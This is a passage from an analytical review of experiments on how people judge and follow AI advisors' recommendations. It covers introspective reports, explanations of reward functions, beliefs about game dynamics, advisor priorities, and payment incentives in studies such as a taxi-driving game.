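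Other evidence suggests that reports given at the time of a choice can be very accurate. Ericsson and Simon discuss a card-sorting experiment in which people seemed to know more than they could say. They put about 72% of cards in the correct pile but stated a correct rule on only 48% of trials. But people guessing between two piles are right half the time, so the usual correction for guessing suggests that they knew the answer on only about 44% of trials. When other researchers repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

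The two positions partly agree. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are planning and what they are focusing on, and Ericsson and Simon accept that people often invent explanations when they have no relevant memory.

### A report written after twelve moves

The taxi question is the kind of general request Ericsson and Simon warn about. By the end of the game, a player may remember two or three moves and build a strategy around them, or describe how they think a sensible taxi driver would behave. They have also just answered questions about following the advice, so they may describe their strategy in those terms even if they hardly looked at the blue square.

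Twelve moves aren't necessarily too many to remember. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people could describe how they had chosen their answers after more than 90% of 30-trial sequences. But they got no feedback, so they had little reason to change their approach. Taxi players see their reward after every step, so they may change plans partway through and then report only the last one.

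A player who decided at the start to explore the city can probably say so, and a player who thought red meant many customers can report that belief. But players are unlikely to know whether the blue square drew them towards nearby cells they would otherwise have ignored. They also can't remember how they would have chosen in the same position with LIME, because they never faced it. Researchers should compare the logs to find out whether the type of explanation changed people's choices.

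Asking about particular moves would work better. Right after the game, researchers could show the player the board from three steps, including at least one override, and ask what they were looking at and which other moves they considered. The board shouldn't show the reward that followed, because a player who sees that a move worked may think of a better reason for it. Asking during the game would give players less time to forget, but Ericsson and Simon argue that having to explain a choice can change how people think about the task.

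Researchers could also apply Nisbett and Wilson's test by asking people who have read the instructions but never played to write down the strategy they expect a player to use. If players' reports predict their moves no better than these guesses do, the reports don't show that players have special insight into how they chose.

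## Experiments on what players are told about the goal and the reward

Players who misunderstand how the game awards points can have a sensible reason to reject good advice. Suppose a taxi player must choose between two areas, and the game ends after either trip. The distant area takes five empty steps to reach and yields two fares of 10 points each. The near area takes one empty step and yields one fare. The advisor recommends the distant area.

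| What the player thinks an empty step costs | Distant area | Near area | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (the real rule) | 20 − 5 = 15 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Distant |
| 2.5 points | 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | Equal |
| 3 points | 20 − 15 = 5 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Near |

A player who believes that an empty step deducts 3 points will override the advice and lose 6 points while expecting to gain 2. If researchers ask about relative confidence, this player can honestly give a high rating. A heatmap of demand wouldn't change their mind, because they already agree with the advisor about where the passengers are.

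The player needs only a rough idea of how a fare compares with an empty step. The distant area is better whenever a fare earns more points than four empty steps lose. Someone who thinks a fare earns 20 points and an empty step loses 2 is wrong about both numbers but still takes the advice.

Other mistakes lead to the same override. A player may know the rule but think that the distant area has only one fare (5 points against 9), or that it takes twelve steps to reach (8 against 9). The logged move is the same in every case, so to find out whether beliefs about the reward are the cause, researchers have to give different players different information about the reward.

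### What the taxi players knew

Schleibaum and colleagues told every player the reward function, and a panel beside the board repeated the instructions during play, so the study can't show how this information affected them. Players without it might have followed the advice less, or more because they had nothing else to base their choices on. A player who thought empty steps took away 3 points would still have passed the comprehension check, which asked only whether to maximise or minimise the reward.

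In this game, a wrong belief about the step penalty might not last long, because the running score drops by 1 after every empty step. Wrong beliefs about distant areas could last much longer, because a player who always overrides advice to go there never sees what they would have scored.

Telling players the rule was still the right decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Otherwise, participants have to guess what the researchers want, and their guesses will differ. The three examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 included conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

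Besides the scoring rule, participants need some idea of how the things they see, including the AI's recommendation, relate to what will happen. The taxi players knew the rule but apparently not how good the advisor was, so they had little basis for deciding how much weight to give the blue square.

Hullman and colleagues would also judge a decision by what the person could have known. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. Likewise, a taxi player who drives to a busy area hasn't made a mistake just because no passenger turns up.

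### Four things an instruction can do

The taxi players' instructions covered one of the four things that researchers can do with an instruction:

| Purpose | Invented example for the taxi game | In the paper's account of the study? |
|---|---|---|
| State the scoring rule | "A drop-off earns 10 points and an empty step loses 1." | Yes |
| State the advisor's objective | "The advisor plans for a nine-hour shift." | No |
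| State how good the advisor is | "By itself, the advisor earns about 7 points per step." | No |
| Pay for performance | "You get 5 cents for every 10 points." | No |

A player can know the scoring rule and still misjudge the advisor's objective. For example, the taxi advisor plans for a longer game than the one people played. Players who know this have a reason to override its advice to set off for a distant area near the end, but others may assume the advisor has accounted for when the game ends.

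### Explaining the scoring rule

Stating a reward function directly seems to work well. Sanneman and Shah compared several ways of explaining one in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Direct information about the reward was effective for both simple and complex reward functions. When the reward depended on more features, people understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Simplified descriptions were the next most effective method and reduced the workload in complex settings. The taxi game's reward function has only two numbers, so most players probably understood it.

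Researchers could check this with a better question than "maximise or minimise?", such as describing the distant and near areas and asking which would earn more. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) had already proposed tests of how well people understand a reward function. Some game studies also act on the results of such checks. For example, Straitouri and colleagues let people play the wildfire game only after they passed a comprehension test.

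A player who knows a rule may not see how it applies to a particular move. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes) tested this with a robot that warned people about losing moves. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing whether explaining the reward makes people take advice.

Each of the 26 participants worked with the robot to fill a six-by-six board with coloured blocks. No row could contain the same colour twice, and no block could touch another of the same colour, even diagonally. When someone picked a block that would eventually make the puzzle impossible, the robot warned them before they placed it. If they placed it anyway, the game ended. The robot told one group only that the move would lead to failure, while for another group it also named the rule that the players would end up breaking.

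Games ended early for 8 of the 10 people whose warnings came without a reason and for 2 of the 10 whose warnings included one. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and report no test of it. Their planned measures were ratings, in which people found the robot more helpful when it gave reasons, but not significantly more intelligent.

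Everyone had learned the rules and practised on short puzzles, so the reason only identified which of those rules would cause trouble several moves later. One person who got no reason wrote that they "did not believe it as it did not give details regarding the wrong step".

The difference could have other explanations. A warning with a reason is longer and harder to miss, and two people who got no reason complained that the robot wasn't forceful enough. A third group that heard an equally long but uninformative warning would have helped separate these effects. The robot was also always right, so the study can't show whether reasons would make people accept wrong warnings too.

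The robot's software tries to work out which part of the reward function a person doesn't know about. For example, a grid might have 10 points in one corner and 100 in another. The software calculates how a good planner would move if they knew about both rewards or only one. If the person heads for the 10 points, the best match is a planner who doesn't know about the 100, so the robot tells the person about it. This method assumes that people plan well and that their mistakes come from not knowing the full reward.

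### Same goal, different beliefs about the ground

People can also choose badly because they misunderstand the dynamics, the rules for what happens after each action. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang changed people's beliefs about the dynamics of a grid world while keeping the goal the same.

The 211 participants helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. A randomly chosen half read that the ground was stable and the edges were safe. The others read that the ground was slippery and the elf could slide off an edge. Participants never saw the elf walk the routes, so they couldn't learn from the results.

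The researchers calculated the best routes by subtracting 1 point per step and 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, they also assumed a one-in-three chance of slipping on any tile next to a hole. Ignoring discounting, the expected loss from crossing one such tile is about 33 points on slippery ground and zero on stable ground, while a detour of six extra steps loses 6 points. Of two players who want the cookie equally, only the one who believes the ground is slippery should therefore take the detour.

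The text changed people's ratings of how likely the elf was to slip near an edge by 1.3 standard deviations with the grass pictures and by 0.9 with the ice pictures. The published estimates imply that it also shifted people's choices of route by about one standard deviation with either set of pictures. The change in slipping ratings accounted for a little over half of this shift with the grass pictures and about a third with the ice pictures.

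The rest of the shift is harder to interpret because the warning began with "BE CAREFUL!", and some people may have taken wide detours because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Shaheen and colleagues tried to avoid this by describing the ground without telling people which route to choose. The split between the two parts of the shift is also less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the texts but could only measure the beliefs.

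The experiment varied the dynamics rather than the reward, and it had no advisor. In one task that resembled taking advice, people saw a planned route and could drag parts of it elsewhere. The researchers report how closely people's final routes matched the ideal ones for stable and slippery ground, but not how often people accepted a plan unchanged. That would have been a direct measure of whether a sentence about the ground changes people's willingness to follow a recommendation.

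This result is a problem for software like that of Tabrez and colleagues. If someone takes a detour around ice that isn't there, the software will look for a part of the reward function that the person doesn't know about. But the person already understands the reward, so a reminder of it won't help.

### An advisor with different priorities

In some games, the player and the advisor can disagree even though both understand the situation perfectly. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated search mission in which safety and speed conflict. At each site, an advisor recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first, and the player decides. The robot protects a soldier from any threat inside but takes about 15 seconds to deploy.

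In the researchers' simulations, an unprotected soldier loses 10 units of health to a threat, and using the robot takes 10 units of time. Suppose a player gives health a weight of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3, while the advisor weights them equally.

| | Expected loss without the robot | Loss with the robot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player, 70% chance of a threat | 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Use it |
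| Advisor, 70% chance of a threat | 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 3.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Go without |
| Player, 30% chance of a threat | 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.1 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Go without |
| Advisor, 30% chance of a threat | 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Go without |

They disagree only when the threat is likely. This fits the simulations, in which mismatched priorities reduced trust mainly on dangerous missions. The simulated players followed the mixture model, accepting advice with a probability equal to their current level of trust.

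The researchers then tested 24 students, who each completed three missions of 40 sites. The students knew that they should protect the soldier and finish quickly, but nobody told them how much time a unit of health was worth. Each mission had a different advisor. One used fixed priorities and assumed that the player shared them. Another learned the player's priorities from their choices but still based its recommendations on its own. The third learned the player's priorities and adopted them.

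| Advisor | Agreement, out of 40 sites | Average trust, from 0 to 1 | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priorities | 28.2 | 0.42 | 45.9 |
| Learned the player's priorities but kept its own | 28.7 | 0.45 | 49.1 |
| Adopted the player's priorities | 35.6 | 0.65 | 51.6 |

Agreement rose from about 70% to 89% with the advisor that adopted the player's priorities, and trust also rose. Performance did not differ significantly.

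The agreement rate could have risen without anyone becoming more willing to take advice. Bhat and colleagues think that the students made similar choices with all three advisors, because they could see the estimated threat level and decide for themselves. The third advisor learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. Even if the students' probability of accepting advice that went against their own preference stayed at 0.3, agreement would rise from 70% to 89% if the share of advice that matched their preference rose from 58% to 84%. The researchers can't measure that share because they didn't record the students' choices before showing the advice.

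The change in trust is more informative, because the students rated their trust after every site. But they gave each rating after learning whether there had been a threat, so the ratings partly reflect luck. In the simulations, even an advisor that shared a very cautious player's priorities could lose that player's trust, because it looked overcautious when it recommended protection at many sites that turned out to have no threat.

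This experiment varied the advisor's values and measured agreement with its advice at every step, but it didn't vary what players were told. A useful follow-up would fix the advisor's priorities and tell only half the players what those priorities are. A player who knows that the advisor puts speed first could still use its advice by giving less weight to recommendations to go in unprotected.

Park and colleagues also varied advisors' values, building three advisors from each participant's own values. They asked participants which advisor they would consult, which they would let draft a message and which they would let act for them. The answers show which advisor people would choose, but not whether they would follow its advice.

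### Working out what the AI is aiming for

If researchers don't tell people an AI agent's objective, people have to infer it from the agent's moves, and they aren't very good at this. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people short sequences of moves on an eight-by-eight grid and asked which of two targets each agent was heading for. People were right only 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing, when the agents hadn't been trained to make their target clear. They did much better when the researchers had trained the agents to move in ways that revealed their target.

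In two other experiments, people played alongside an AI partner. Each player could reach two of four targets, and the pair scored when both reached the same type, such as a star, without colliding. The researchers told 190 people which target to reach. Another 400 people chose their own target and got 5 cents each time they reached the same type as the AI. They knew what earned points but had to work out where the AI was going.

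These experiments had different people and AI partners, so comparing them can't show the effect of telling people the goal. The closest thing to a comparison comes from a model trained on the moves of people who knew their target. It correctly predicted 79% of moves by other people in that experiment and 73% in the experiment where people chose their own target. People may have moved differently when they had to guess, but the model could also have done worse just because the setting was new.

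Participants were randomly assigned to one of five AI partners. Pairs scored highest when the AI took into account how people would interpret its moves. None of the three experiments gave people advice to follow or ignore. Still, if people struggle to tell which of two targets an agent is heading for, few taxi players will work out from twelve blue squares that the advisor is planning for a nine-hour shift.

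Stating the objective doesn't guarantee that people understand it either. One person who ignored the puzzle robot's warnings had started to see it as a competitor, although Tabrez and colleagues had explained that the game was collaborative. Researchers can check people's understanding by asking them to predict what the AI will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants read a chatbot's instructions and then predicted its choices, earning 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of its average answer. A taxi study could pay players to predict where the blue square will appear.

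### Knowing the reward but not the agent

Players who know exactly how a game awards points may still not know how well an agent plays it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) gave all participants an explicit scoring rule for a grid game. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green ball 2 and a red ball −2. Players lost 3 points for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants took a short quiz and played three practice games. The analysis covers 280 people.

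In each of five rounds, participants watched an agent play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then created a new agent using whichever available policy best matched the corrections. Most participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had given corrections, another on a random board, and a third on a board where the two agents' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and automatically got the new agent.

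The researchers warned the groups that saw demonstrations that an update could make the agent worse, but neither this warning nor the scoring rule was enough to protect people from bad updates. When the new agent was worse on average across 18 boards, people who had seen it on the original board chose correctly only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for those who had seen the most revealing board.

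The people who got it wrong weren't necessarily careless. An update can improve play on one board and worsen it on others, so someone who had seen only the board where it helped had good reason to accept it. By the standard of Hullman and her co-authors, that was a sensible decision based on poor information.

At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent should play a game in which a higher score earned them a bigger bonus. People who had seen the most revealing boards chose the agent most often, but only the difference from the random-board group was significant. Solomon and colleagues also asked participants how the agent's skill compared with their own, from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"), with 4 meaning the same. The averages were below 4, so people generally thought they were better than the agent. Everyone could answer this question, unlike the taxi question about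 overrides.

The experiment varied the demonstrations of the agent, not the reward, goal or dynamics. It measured whether people would hand over a whole game to the agent, which differs from taking advice one move at a time. Someone may want to keep control of a game and still accept most of an advisor's suggestions.

People's beliefs about an agent's ability can also affect which of its actions they prefer, as Dandekar and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment cited by Shaheen and colleagues. In the taxi game, players might see a strange move as a clever plan if they are told the advisor is excellent, but as a mistake if they are told it is mediocre.

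### False instructions and contrary experience

In simple games of repeated choice, psychologists have found that a false instruction can affect players for a surprisingly long time, even when they see the results of their choices. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to choose between pairs of unfamiliar symbols, each with its own chance of a reward. Before the game, a message falsely described one symbol as having "the best chance of being correct". People then made 240 choices and saw the result each time.

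The false message kept influencing people's choices despite the feedback. The final analysis covers 103 people and excludes those who failed to learn which symbols were better in the other pairs, so the participants who kept favouring the recommended symbol could learn from results. Tardiff and colleagues also cite studies in which accurate advice improved people's choices.

The researchers compared several models of how the message worked. In the one that fitted best, people learn the symbol's true value but add a bonus ρ when they choose:

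P(recommended) = 1 / (1 + exp[(Q(other) − Q(recommended) − ρ) / β])

Here β measures how random the choices are. Suppose someone has learned that the recommended symbol pays off 30% of the time and the other one 70%. With β = 0.2 and no bonus, they choose the recommended symbol 12% of the time. A bonus of 0.3 raises this to 38%.

*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* draws on other studies to give a different explanation, that the instruction changes how people learn from results. For example, they might adjust their estimate of how often the recommended symbol pays off four times as much after a success as after a failure. If the symbol actually pays off 30% of the time, their estimate would then settle at around 63%.

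Predictions about confidence differ between these explanations. If the message affects only the choice, people should admit that the other symbol is better while still sometimes choosing the recommended one. If it distorts learning, they should believe that the recommended symbol is good. Their choices might look similar in both cases, but a confidence rating on each choice could distinguish the two.

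The message in this experiment was closer to a single piece of advice than to a statement of the goal, and a player's choice didn't affect which symbols came next. The rewards were also random, so a failure didn't prove the message wrong. A false statement about how many points a step loses in the taxi game would be easier to detect, because every empty step loses exactly 1 point. Players might believe a false statement that the advisor is excellent for as long as they believed the message about the symbol, because any bad result could be bad luck.

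### Paying players by the same rule

Payment can change the goal even when the instructions stay the same. Suppose researchers tell taxi players to maximise their score but pay them only for fares. A distant area has two fares but takes 15 empty steps to reach, so it is worth 5 points, while the near area is still worth 9. The advisor correctly recommends the near area, but the player would earn twice as much money in the distant one. A player who overrode the advice would be responding to the payment as they understood it, rather than showing distrust of the advisor.

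A flat fee can have the opposite effect. Players paid the same whatever they score earn the most per hour by finishing quickly, and clicking the blue square every time is a quick way to finish. Agreement would then be high even if the players had no opinion of the advisor. For these reasons, Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers use the same scoring rule to pay participants and to evaluate their decisions.

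Solomon and colleagues followed this principle when they tied the bonus in the last game to the player's score. In the symbol experiment, everyone got $20 regardless of how they did, so they lost no money by trusting the false message. Tying pay to performance might have made them abandon it sooner, but the researchers didn't test this. Schleibaum and colleagues describe the taxi players as "incentivized" to earn a high reward but mention no payment for it. A player who only wanted to finish could have followed every piece of advice without looking at the explanations.
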